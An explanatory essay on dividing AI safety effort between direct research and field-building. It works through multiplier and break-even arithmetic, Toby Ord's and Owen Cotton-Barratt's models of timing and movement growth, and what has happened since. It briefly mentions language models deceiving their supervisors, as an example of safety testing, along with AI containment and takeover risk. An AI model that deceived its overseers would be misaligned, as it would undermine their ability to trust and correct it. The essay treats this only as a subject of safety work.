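# How to divide effort between AI safety research and building the AI safety field

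## The choice and the basic arithmetic

AI safety is the effort to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether people misuse AI systems or the systems act against their developers' intentions. Some people in the field do research or policy work on these risks. Others build the field by recruiting, training, funding and organising the people who do that work. Both groups come from the same small workforce. *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the field had a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. When a researcher spends a year running a training course, the field loses a year of research and gains whatever the trainees go on to do. How much effort should go to field-building depends on a few quantities, most of which nobody has measured well.

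### Direct work and field-building

Direct work means technical research, policy work or any other activity meant to reduce AI risk itself. Some writers call it object-level work. An engineer who tests whether a language model will deceive its supervisors is doing direct work, and so is a lawyer who drafts incident-reporting rules for AI companies.

Field-building is work that increases the number, skill or productivity of people doing direct work. It is also called capacity-building, movement building or meta work. Examples from 80,000 Hours include fellowships that offer newcomers training and contacts, career advice, conferences, university groups, shared offices, podcasts and grantmaking. Definitions vary. *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes maintaining funding systems. The EA Forum's *Field building* covers any attempt to found a field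 or influence an existing one. (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good.) Wider definitions give field-building a larger share of present effort, so two people can quote different shares even if they agree on who is doing what.

Many jobs combine direct work with field-building. A professor may spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students. A policy expert may draft a bill that teaches legislators about the subject whether or not it passes. 80,000 Hours says that SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, was probably many policymakers' first exposure to the main questions of AI governance. In *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that direct work wins some new supporters but is usually not a very effective way to win them, so people still have to choose between the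 two. He makes an exception for areas without a track record, where showing that somebody can do something useful may be among the best ways to recruit.

Counting hours rather than people makes the arithmetic easier. The professor's supervision counts as field-building, and the professor's own experiments as direct work. An hour that does both goes in the category where it has the larger effect. This convention is rough and will undercount field-building by researchers who mentor on the side.

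### The multiplier argument

The usual argument for field-building is that an hour spent bringing in others yields more than an hour of direct work. Asya Bergal (2026) gives a simple version in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Bergal works on the team that funds such projects at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In the example, a person can spend a few months on direct work, or spend them getting an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of the friend's career. The second option takes a few months from the person's own direct work but adds a whole career to the field, so it nearly doubles the person's lifetime contribution.

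The argument is older than the present field. In *The haste consideration*, an essay for the 80,000 Hours blog, Matt Wage asked how long it would take to persuade one person at least as effective as oneself to become an effective altruist. He guessed less than two years for most people who went about it strategically. He then compared a person who does nothing altruistic for two years and then does good for the rest of their life with one who spends the two years persuading a successor and does nothing afterwards. The second life produces at least as much good as the first because, by assumption, the successor is at least as effective and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. Two years of persuasion are then worth all the remaining years of doing good. The logic holds, but the conclusion depends entirely on these assumptions, which one could doubt.

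Bergal says the argument depends on two premises. One is the value of the direct work that the field-builder gives up, which varies a great deal from person to person. If an employer's second choice would do a job nearly as well, the field loses little when the first choice leaves for field-building. 80,000 Hours strongly recommends field-building, but it reports that AI safety employers often see a significant gap between the best and second-best candidates, and that top performers are considerably more productive than their colleagues. The field loses a lot when those people give up direct work. Bergal directs the recommendation at the marginal hires of larger organisations, the people these organisations only just decide to take on, and admits to having no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work.

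The other premise is that the field-builder can bring in people of similar ability. Bergal's main evidence is a pair of surveys suggesting that deliberate efforts change careers. The multiplier argument, however, depends on the number of counterfactual entrants, meaning people who joined the field but would not have done so without a programme. Someone who takes a course but would have found a research job anyway adds nothing to this number, except perhaps by arriving sooner or better prepared.

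The estimated impact of field-building depends heavily on how much it raises people's chances of joining the field, as an example from 80,000 Hours shows. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in the field. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of the 1,000 about 10% more likely to join, which it presents as a modest figure. On that assumption, BlueDot, with a staff of seven, is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. At 1%, it would be responsible for about ten.

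### A break-even rule

A short formula puts the two premises together with time. It is a deliberate simplification, drawn up here for illustration and not taken from the literature. One year of field-building beats one year of direct work when

n × q × (T − L) > 1

Here n is the number of counterfactual entrants that a year of field-building brings in, and q is their productivity relative to the field-builder's in direct work. T is the horizon, the time left in which work can still affect the outcome. Most writers on AI take it to end when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. L is the training lag, the time from first contact with a newcomer to their first useful work. Each entrant therefore has T − L useful years. The left side is the entrants' total output in that time, and the 1 on the right is the year of direct work that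 the field-builder gave up.

Suppose entrants are half as productive as the field-builder (q = 0.5) and the lag is one year (L = 1). If a year of field-building brings in three entrants, they do 1.5 years' worth of work in each year after the lag. The field-builder breaks even at a horizon of about 1.7 years, so nearly anyone who expects transformative AI to be more than two years away should prefer field-building. If a year of field-building brings in only 0.3 entrants on average, they add 0.15 years' worth of work per year, and breaking even takes about 7.7 years. A person who expects transformative AI within five years should then stay in research.

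Reasonable people could hold either value of n for the same organisation. If BlueDot had seven staff for five years, that would be 35 staff-years, so 100 careers would be about three per staff-year and ten careers about 0.3. The number of staff-years is also uncertain, because the team may have been smaller at the start and the courses also rely on facilitators who aren't staff. Wage's guess of one equally effective person in two years corresponds to n = 0.5 and q = 1, which breaks even after two useful years.

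The lag matters most when the horizon is short, because new entrants can't help if the horizon ends before they are ready. One commenter on Bergal's essay reported that many people, including some university students, did useful work less than a year after first getting involved. If L is half a year instead of one, the two break-even horizons fall to about 1.2 and 7.2 years, which is a large change only for the first.

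The formula leaves out several things, and most of the omissions make field-building look better than it is. It counts the entrants' previous work as worthless, as Wage did explicitly, although a doctor who leaves public health for AI policy gives up useful work. It assumes that nobody leaves the field before the horizon, and it excludes salaries and mentors' time. It also has no term for damage, although q could be negative. 80,000 Hours mentions newcomers who do a bad job or alienate potential allies, and Bergal mentions programmes that misrepresent the field's ideas or empower people who make it worse. Both accept that such harms are real but think the benefits outweigh them.

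By contrast, one omission understates the value of field-building. Some field-building makes existing workers more productive without bringing in anyone new. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, a guide to coordination among people with shared aims, points out that making 1,000 people 1% more effective is like adding ten people. A job board or shared office that achieved this would have almost no training lag, and its value would grow with the size of the field.

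### Why the rule does not put everyone on field-building

The formula compares one more year of field-building with one more year of direct work, given what everyone else is doing. As people switch, n falls, so even if the left side came to 3, it would not follow that every researcher should switch.

Economists call this the law of diminishing returns. In a textbook chapter, Daly and Farley argue for it by supposing it false. If each extra labourer on a ten-acre wheat farm added more than the one before, all farm workers would end up on that one farm, and enough of them could grow the world's wheat in a flowerpot. Similarly, if each extra recruiter added more than the one before, everyone in AI safety would recruit and nobody would do research.

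Recruitment, like the wheat farm, has diminishing returns. The first programmes reach people who were already interested and needed only an introduction, while later ones have to search more widely. Newcomers also need supervision. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations could not absorb all the promising juniors, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few before quality drops. An entrant who finds no mentor and no job contributes little, however good the course was. A larger community also has more trouble spreading information and maintaining good norms, according to 80,000 Hours.

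People dividing a field's effort need to know the marginal return, which is the amount that one more unit of effort adds. The average return is the total value divided by all the effort so far, and it can be much higher. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* gives the example of an area in which 1,000 people have each produced 10 units of value, while the next person would add 5. Someone deciding whether to join should use the 5. When a field can divide its people between two activities, the best split makes the marginal returns equal. If one more field-builder would add more than one more researcher, researchers should move to field-building until the difference is gone. 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to problem areas and to the balance between immediate impact and investment in a community's future abilities.

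An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A field has 1,000 people. In a given year b of them do field-building and the rest do direct work. Together the field-builders bring in 20√b counterfactual entrants, each half as productive as an existing member. The square root builds in diminishing returns: the first field-builder brings in 20 people, the 25th adds about two and the 100th about one. If each entrant has Y useful years before the horizon, the total amount of direct work that results from the year's decision is

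(1,000 − b) + 0.5 × Y × 20√b

One more field-builder takes away one year of direct work and adds 5Y/√b years. The loss and gain are equal when √b = 5Y, so the best number of field-builders is b = 25Y².

| Useful years per entrant | Best number of field-builders | Entrants that year | Total direct work, in person-years | Total if all 1,000 do field-building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 | 1,025 | 316 |
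| 2 | 100 | 200 | 1,100 | 632 |
| 5 | 625 | 500 | 1,625 | 1,581 |

With no field-builders, the total is 1,000 in every row. When entrants have one useful year, the best policy raises that total by only 2.5%, and sending everyone into field-building cuts it by more than two thirds.

The average return is a poor guide to whether the field should hire more field-builders. In the first row, 25 field-builders bring in 100 people, four each, and each entrant contributes half a year of work. The average field-builder therefore produces two years of direct work for one year of effort, but the 26th would add slightly less than a researcher does. If the field kept moving researchers into field-building until the average return fell to 1, it would have 100 field-builders and a total of 1,000, the same as if it had never recruited anyone. This is a reason for caution with programme evaluations that divide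 all entrants by all staff, as the BlueDot calculation above does, because the average can be good even when the field already has too many field-builders.

The horizon has an even larger effect. With a training lag of one year, the three rows of the table correspond to horizons of two, three and six years, and the best share of field-builders rises from 2.5% to 10% to 62.5%. Part of this sensitivity comes from the square root, which makes the best number of field-builders rise with the square of the useful years. If returns diminished faster, the best share would change less. The example also treats every entrant as a direct worker, but some would recruit others, and that growth compounds.

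A field has to choose the number of field-builders, b, without knowing the number of useful years, Y. If it plans for five useful years and gets one, its total is 625 person-years when it could have been 1,025. If it plans for one and gets five, its total is 1,225 when it could have been 1,625. Both mistakes lose 400 person-years, but that is a larger fraction of the total when time turns out to be short. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected number of useful years is three and the best number of field-builders is 225, which leaves the total 100 person-years below the ideal in either case.

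## Toby Ord's 2014 case for growing first and researching later

Under the break-even rule, a year of research is equally useful whenever someone does it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that timing can change the value of the same work by a factor of ten or more. He was writing about existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and AI was his main example. He recommended that people trying to reduce these risks spend more of the following decade building capacity and choosing a direction, and leave more of the research on specific risks to later decades.

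### Five effects of timing

Ord calls the difficulty of seeing a distant threat clearly "nearsightedness", and it is a reason to leave research until later. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that another risk mattered more, that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that policy work would have done more good, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. In any of these cases, she could not have known at the start, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew.

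The other four effects favour early work. One is course setting, which means checking whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. Ord's example is a community that trains many specialists against one risk when it needs people with more general skills. If someone notices the mistake early, fewer people train for the wrong job.

Self-improvement covers education, better management and political influence, but Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep. A student who gets a degree at 20 has more years to use it than one who gets it at 50. He thinks a particularly important improvement for a movement is lowering the risk that it collapses or cuts off its own potential to grow.

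Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Movement building can do better because recruits bring in further recruits, and Ord expected growth of more than 10% a year until the people who were easiest to reach had joined. Growth then levels off, and he suggested treating the whole episode as a single lasting improvement, like an increase from $10,000 to $1,000,000 in what an organisation can raise each year. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast might fill with noise, lose its original values or fall apart.

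Serial depth is the need to do some things in order. Builders have to finish one storey before they start the next, and deep research may also have stages that extra staff cannot shorten. This is the only one of the five effects that favours starting the research itself early, and Ord was least certain of it. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

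Nearsightedness matters less when building flexible resources, such as money, political influence, earning potential and advocates for the cause. Research on a specific risk is useful only if the researcher guessed the problem correctly, but a fund can pay for whatever the final steps turn out to be. Recruits are flexible too, as long as they are able and willing to change subject. Training people in one narrow technique loses some of this advantage.

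Ord therefore expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement building or course setting, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

### The numbers and the horizon behind them

Ord offered three rough figures, which he called plausible but did not derive. Specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the expected value of later research. Labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might produce ten times as much value. An hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later labour.

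A return of that size takes a long time to build up. Suppose an hour of movement building brings in one hour of new labour, which then grows by a fixed percentage each year as recruits bring in others. At 20% a year, it would reach about a hundred hours after 25 years, but only about six after ten years and two and a half after five. At 14% a year, reaching a hundred hours would take about 35 years. A shorter horizon also reduces the penalty for early research, because a threat five years away is easier to see than one 30 years away.

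Ord assumed that roughly human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. He took this from a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), in which 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of such AI. He reported a median of 2050 among respondents from the top 100 AI researchers. AI Impacts' summary of the results, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, gives 2022 as the median date for a 10% chance. Ord's schedule left much of the specific research until after 2024, so the experts' estimates implied roughly a one-in-ten chance that human-level AI would arrive before then.

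Ord allowed for some early research where it would improve the movement's direction or growth. People might need it to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts deserve attention. It might also give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers in large numbers. And it would help with fundraising and recruitment, since a movement that stays abstract for too long is hard to keep together.

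A reader who replied in 2014 argued for more early research. The reader wrote that people who only talk about doing research will "attract people who like to talk about research", and that concrete work teaches things that planning cannot. The reader also warned that the movement might disband before it started the research, and thought a talented AI researcher should probably do research in any case and leave recruiting to people who are good at it.

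The exceptions make Ord's advice harder to apply. Almost any early project could attract a recruit or teach somebody something, and he doesn't explain how to tell how much research is enough for these purposes.

### Cotton-Barratt's case for scenarios in which AI comes soon

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at FHI, agreed that Ord's considerations mostly favour growth and course setting in the short term. But he also considered the chance that AI arrives soon, in which case only people already working on its safety could help, whereas many more would have had the chance to work on it if AI arrived late.

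To compare the two cases, he defined "soon" as within 20 years, which meant by 2035, and "later" as the five decades after that. The value of a little extra work on either problem is the probability of facing it multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. Nobody knew how hard the problems were, so he assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and one extra researcher adds ten times as much to a group of 10 as to a group of 100. This gives a first model:

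value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p<sub>S</sub> ÷ p<sub>L</sub>) × (n<sub>S</sub> ÷ n<sub>L</sub>) × (r<sub>L</sub> ÷ r<sub>S</sub>)

S stands for soon and L for later. For each scenario, p is its probability, n is the relevance of present work to it, and r is the total work the problem will receive before its deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected colleagues' estimates of these ratios and of a fourth ratio for a second model.

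| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon to AI later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work the problem will receive, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so extra work for the soon scenario is worth about three times as much as extra work for the later one, even though the later one is more than four times as likely.

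The first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do later. The second assumes the opposite extreme, that all work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially until the deadline. Someone who raises the total by 1% today then leaves it 1% higher at every later date, and with logarithmic returns that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. The value of an extra unit of work therefore depends on the percentage it adds to the total, which depends on how much work has already been done. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work for the later scenario is now worth about 1.5 times as much as work for the soon one.

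Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. The second assumes that growth never levels off, which favours the later scenario, and both depend heavily on the logarithm. The estimates are also weak evidence, since multiplying the lowest ones for the first model gives about 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives about 150. He acknowledged that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

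Much of Ord's advice still holds under these results. Cotton-Barratt concluded that work on the later problem is useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts, and that people should design it with that in mind. He disagreed with Ord about planning for a single date, preferring a portfolio with separate efforts for each scenario. He tentatively thought that the soon scenario was getting too little effort.

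There was also a psychological reason to expect people to neglect preparing for AI that comes soon. If the chance of that is 1%, those who prepared will look foolish in the other 99% of cases. In the LessWrong discussion of *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt was asked for examples and suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, working on containment and collecting good data on human values. He accepted that all of these might prove useless.

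The argument is still disputed. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, accepts that short timelines are more neglected but points out that longer ones give money, staff and understanding more time to grow. Its estimates suggest that people who can do direct work immediately should often focus on short timelines, while funders may do more good by focusing on timelines of about a decade.

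### How the advice looks twelve years later

Ord's horizon is still consistent with his own forecast. His median date for transformative AI in *Broad Timelines* (2026) is 2038, although others now expect it much sooner. His growth assumption has also held up. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count of organisations by Stephen McAleese, found the equivalent of 604 full-time technical workers in 2025. It found another 500 at non-technical organisations, whose staff had grown by about 30% a year since 2010, faster than the 14% to 20% that underlies a hundredfold return. This growth does not show how much an hour of recruiting achieved, because many people may have joined after seeing what AI could do. Growth in the non-technical group sped up around 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

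The record on nearsightedness is mixed. Some early safety research became central to modern AI, above all reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes how Paul Christiano and other safety researchers began with simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied the method to language models. This led to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger.

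This was specific research, done within the decade that Ord wanted to devote mainly to growth, and it clearly worked on later systems. It is less clear whether it made anyone safer. Ngo thinks someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done nearly the same engineering, which resembles Ord's worry about work that mainstream researchers would do anyway. Ngo also argues that the method helped make ChatGPT usable, and that ChatGPT's success drew many billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. If Christiano is right, the research did less to speed up AI, but it also contributed less to ChatGPT, which made the method famous.

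Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, is less clearly of direct use. In a comment on the opening post of *What just happened*, an early contributor sees little connection between this work and the AI systems that companies are now developing. Ngo disagrees and considers it the only part of alignment research that is reliably good to promote, because deep scientific theories sometimes apply far beyond the cases that inspired them. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* rates agent foundations at 3 out of 10 for helpfulness and 8 out of 10 for educational value, though these scores are admittedly subjective.

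Those scores fit Ord's exceptions fairly well, and so does Christiano's answer in *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*. He expected the field's current algorithms to be useful mainly for speeding up the development of later ones and giving researchers practice. He did not expect companies to deploy the current ones directly.

Growth had a downside that Ord did not foresee. He worried that new members might change a movement's values, but his essay does not mention recruits who go on to build the dangerous technology. Ngo describes how people concerned about AI risk courted prominent figures in Silicon Valley, and how Elon Musk and Sam Altman responded by founding OpenAI. Several commenters questioned whether this was an avoidable mistake. One thought that drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to make some people race towards it. Another argued that it is good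 to have at least one leading company that takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously. The answer depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts to feature on the EA Forum, brought back Ord's essay and asked readers whether the past decade's resources had gone to the right places. In a poll, readers voted on whether the community should have invested more in its own growth at the expense of research. The poll concerned effective altruism as a whole, and only three voters explained their answers, so it is weak evidence about AI safety in particular. The user Mjreard agreed slightly, with some hesitation about second-guessing a marked success, but thought the community still lacked the talent and power to address its largest problems and had several times drained people and money from projects that were growing well.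 Ulf Graf suggested the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones, as a model worth funding. Clara Torres Latorre, whose answer depended largely on the time horizon, wrote that people who expect AI risk soon have more influence on the discussion than their forecasts deserve.

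## Cotton-Barratt's model of how movements grow, 2015

Ord expected a movement's growth to level off once the people who were easiest to reach had joined. In *How valuable is movement growth*, Cotton-Barratt worked out what this means for the value of one more member. If a movement will eventually reach a certain size anyway, a recruiter only helps it get there sooner, and the gain depends mainly on that size. The article mostly discusses effective altruism and global poverty, but it also applies the model to existential risk.

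### Awareness and inclination

Cotton-Barratt describes each person by their awareness, which is how much they know about the movement, and their inclination, which is how favourably they see it or would see it if they knew more. Members are high on both. Opponents know a lot about the movement and dislike it. Almost nobody knows about a young movement, so it grows mostly as people become aware of it. Their inclination may shift a little as they learn.

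Members tell others about the movement, and newcomers are more likely to form a good opinion of it if most informed people already have one. Opponents have the reverse effect and can also obstruct policy. Cotton-Barratt thought that a small movement without opponents might change policy more easily than a larger one with vocal opponents.

He distinguished four long-run outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | Cotton-Barratt's example |
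|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The movement is large enough to do all the useful work, so it stops recruiting | Fundraising for a specific project |
| Collapse | People turn against the movement or lose interest, and it shrinks | Marxism |
| Controversy | Almost everyone knows about the movement, but many do not support it | Abortion |
| Acceptance | Almost everyone knows about the movement and agrees with it | Ending the use of lead in consumer products |

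Cotton-Barratt thought most large movements can expect controversy. He ruled out saturation for effective altruism because the movement would not run out of useful things to do. A reader of the original forum post objected that growth could level off in the same way once the movement had reached everyone it could efficiently persuade. This also seems the more relevant limit for AI safety, since the field could run out of suitable recruits long before it runs out of problems.

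The best kind of outreach depends on what determines the movement's eventual size. Publicity, such as a stunt that newspapers report widely, raises awareness. Advocacy, such as a persuasive opinion piece, reaches fewer people but improves their inclination towards the movement. Publicity usually gets the movement to its eventual size faster if that size is fixed, but advocacy may be worth more if people's opinions determine the size. *Movement building*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, calls the model influential among people who build the effective altruism community.

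### What one recruit is worth

Suppose the eventual size is fixed and a recruiter brings in a few extra people today. The movement then reaches every later stage of its growth slightly earlier. Over the long run, it skips a short period at its current size and gains an equally long period at its eventual size. If everyone does the same amount of work whenever they do it, the gain is

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time by which growth is advanced

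Tomasik's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* gives a series of numbers that makes this easy to check. A quantity grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, then stays at 50 for fifteen periods until the end of the world, for a total of 884. If growth starts one period earlier, the series loses the 1 and gains another 50 at the end, so the total rises by (50 − 1) × 1 = 49, to 933. That is an increase of only 5.5%, though someone who saw only the first few periods would think that starting earlier had nearly doubled everything. Tomasik used the example to argue that Wage had exaggerated the value of recruiting people quickly.

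In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra recruits advance its growth by one day. This adds a day's work from each of the 90,000 people yet to join, or about 250 person-years in total, so each recruit is worth about 25 years of direct work.

All else being equal, a recruit is worth about 2.5 years if the movement will stop at 20,000 members and about 2,500 years if it will reach 10 million. The recruiter does the same work in both cases, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from the forecast of how many people will eventually join.

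The 25 years come from assuming that the movement keeps growing by 10 people a day. It would then need about 25 years to reach 100,000, and one extra member today would leave it one member ahead on every day until then. If growth speeds up, the lead becomes larger than one person but lasts for less time, and its total over time stays the same.

In Cotton-Barratt's formula, the movement would eventually have found the same number of members without the recruiter. Recruiting someone can therefore be worth much less than that person's whole career, especially when the movement has nearly finished growing. The multiplier argument, by contrast, credits the recruiter with the whole career.

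Whether a fixed eventual size is realistic depends on what recruits would otherwise have done. Marketing researchers distinguish acceleration, which brings in customers who would have bought the product later, from expansion, which wins customers who would never have bought it. In *Decomposing the Value of Word-of-Mouth Seeding Programs*, Libai, Muller and Peres (2012) simulated two competing brands in 12 social networks, ten of them exact copies of real networks. One brand gave its product to some people early so that they would talk about it. When it chose these people at random, acceleration produced 26% of the gain on average, and customers won from the other brand produced the rest. If AI safety competes with other careers for the same engineers, expansion may matter there too, and Cotton-Barratt's formula would undervalue recruits who would otherwise never have joined. But the study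 simulated consumers, so its 26% figure can't be used to estimate acceleration's share in AI safety.

The simulations also show how an early evaluation can overstate a programme's effect. In one network, the programme seemed to raise the brand's value by 120% after five periods, but the long-run gain was only 65%, because many of the apparent extra customers would have bought the product later anyway. An evaluator who counts a course's graduates after a year could make the same mistake.

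Cotton-Barratt gave another reason to discount a simple count of new members. His formula assumes that awareness grows along with membership. If a recruiter persuades ten people who already consider themselves almost members to fill in a form, the movement uses up some of its easiest recruits without replacing them. He thought members gained this way should count for as little as a tenth of their number.

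He also applied the method to effective altruism, which he estimated had 3,000 people. His estimates of its eventual size ran from 50,000 people at the 10th percentile to 50 million at the 90th, doing between $250 million and $50 billion of direct work a year, a 200-fold range. The average was about $10 billion a year, and after several discounts he valued a recruit at about $300,000. He described the numbers as "basically pulled out of my head" but would have been mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. The reader who questioned saturation would not have been surprised by an error that large.

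Growth since then makes the top of that range look less likely. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, a forum post written nine years after Wage's essay, reports that effective altruism grew by more than 50% a year around 2010 but only about 10% a year in 2018–2020. Its author had seen similar patterns in AI safety, although McAleese's count shows the field growing rapidly through 2025.

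### How faster growth can make a movement smaller

Outreach that is likely to cause controversy can change a movement's eventual size as well as when it reaches that size. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 that gains 10 members a day and is heading for a million. A controversial opportunity would bring in 300 people, a month's worth of growth, but permanently put off 1% of those who might join. At the movement's current size, 1% is only 100 people, so it appears to gain 200.

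The opportunity looks much worse over a longer period. Advancing growth by a month is worth about 81,000 person-years, since 990,000 people each contribute an extra month. But the movement ends up with 10,000 fewer members at its full size, and over 20 years they would have done 200,000 person-years of work, more than twice the gain. The loss overtakes the gain about eight years after the movement stops growing.

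Small changes in opinion can greatly change a movement's size because committed supporters are rare. Suppose people's inclination to join follows a bell curve in a population of about a billion, and only those at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average join. The movement then has about 72,000 members. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 standard deviations adds 35,000 members, an increase of almost half. Cotton-Barratt concluded that effective altruists should avoid hostility and needless controversy, and generally prefer advocacy to publicity.

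Cotton-Barratt assumed the bell curve and had no measurements of how much advocacy moves the threshold or how long the effect lasts. His advice to avoid needless offence depends less on the exact numbers than his dollar values do.

### The value of a recruit before a deadline

Cotton-Barratt's formula counts all future work, including work done after the movement reaches full size. In the example with 10 million members, the movement would take about two decades to reach that size even if it kept its initial percentage growth. Most of the 2,500 years would be worthless to a field whose work stops mattering when transformative AI arrives.

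The calculation that follows extends the model to a deadline and is not part of the 2015 article. Suppose a field grows at a rate g and only its members bring in new members. One extra person today becomes e<sup>gt</sup> people after t years, because the recruit finds others, who find others in turn. Adding up their work until the horizon T gives

value of one recruit ≤ (e<sup>gT</sup> − 1) ÷ g person-years

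This is Cotton-Barratt's formula with the size at the deadline in place of the eventual size. The table gives the maximum for several growth rates. A g of 0.25 means growth of about 28% a year, because growth compounds continuously.

| Growth rate g | 3 years left | 5 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 10 | 45 |
| 0.40 | 5.8 | 16 | 134 |

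With g at 0.25, a recruit is worth at most about 4.5 person-years if three years remain, and 45 if ten remain. The recruit's own work makes up three of those 4.5 person-years but only ten of the 45, and the rest comes from compounding.

A movement's eventual size also matters less when the deadline is near. If the movement with 10,000 members kept growing at its initial percentage rate, it would have about 30,000 after three years. With a deadline in three years, a recruit would be worth at most about 5.4 person-years, whether the movement was heading for 100,000 members or 10 million.

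Having only three years left also changes the assessment of the controversial opportunity. The 300 recruits would add up to 1,600 person-years, while a movement 1% smaller throughout would lose about 550. Cotton-Barratt likewise said that publicity becomes more valuable relative to advocacy when early work matters much more than later work. Neither calculation includes the harm that new opponents could do to legislation, which may be the main concern for people who work on AI policy.

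Tomasik made the general point about deadlines without the formula. His deadline was the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A movement would have gained a lot by starting a year earlier if it was still growing steeply when AGI arrived, but little if it had already levelled off.

The table's figures are upper bounds for an average recruit, and the real values are probably well below them, partly because members do not cause all of a field's growth. 80,000 Hours attributes part of AI safety's growth to public interest in AI, and Cotton-Barratt warned that recruiting has a much smaller long-term effect when outside events drive a movement's growth. If members cause only half of a growth rate of 0.25, the recruit's value over ten years falls from 45 to about 20 person-years, but the value over three years falls only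 from 4.5 to 3.6.

If recruits spend their first year training and do no research or recruiting, the maximum falls from 4.5 to 2.6 person-years with three years left, and from 45 to 34 with ten. The formula also counts every hour as direct work, although members must spend some of their time recruiting to sustain the growth. In 2021, Sempere and Trammell modelled the separate problem of how members should divide their time from year to year.

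Compounding also weakens as recruiters run out of good candidates. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* describes this from personal experience. Its author did the most good by recruiting close friends at school and university, while later recruiting achieved less than the author's own direct work. The post suggests that the best amount of recruiting may be a month of full-time work for some university students and a year for others.

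Calculations over long periods are the most vulnerable to this. Tomasik considers a movement that was growing by 50% a year in 1975. If that growth had continued, a year of work in 1975 would have been worth almost 192,000 years of work in 2005. That might be true of a rare founder like the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped start the modern animal-rights movement, but Tomasik thinks even that movement would probably have appeared without him.

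### What a larger movement costs

In a foreword added in November 2017, Cotton-Barratt still agreed with the article's points but thought it had left out an important one, that larger movements need more communication and coordination. Since direct work also has diminishing returns, doubling a movement's size may produce much less than double the value.

To see how much this could matter, suppose, as an invented rule, that a movement's output rises with the square root of its size, so four times as many members produce twice as much. In the example with 10,000 members, if the movement will reach 100,000, one recruit is then worth about 12 extra years of direct work today, compared with 25 under the original formula. If it will reach 10 million, the value falls from about 2,500 years to about 170. Recruiting still comes out well ahead in both cases, but the possibility of enormous growth dominates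 the calculation less.

Cotton-Barratt also noted that people differ in how much they can contribute to a problem. The best community might include as many as possible of the people who are very well placed to help, and few others, so that the core can still coordinate. For some problems, that community could be quite small. He thought he had overlooked this in 2015 because his main example, global poverty, benefits from more supporters even when it already has many.

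Hiring in related organisations is consistent with this. *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful* (abrahamrowe, 2025) draws on several dozen hiring rounds at around 15 organisations that aim for a large social impact. Each role attracted hundreds or thousands of candidates, yet the organisations struggled to find the talent they wanted. More applicants of the same kind would not solve that problem. But some of the difficulty may come from the hiring process, since the organisations also had trouble finding good recruiters.

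### Direct work as a way to recruit

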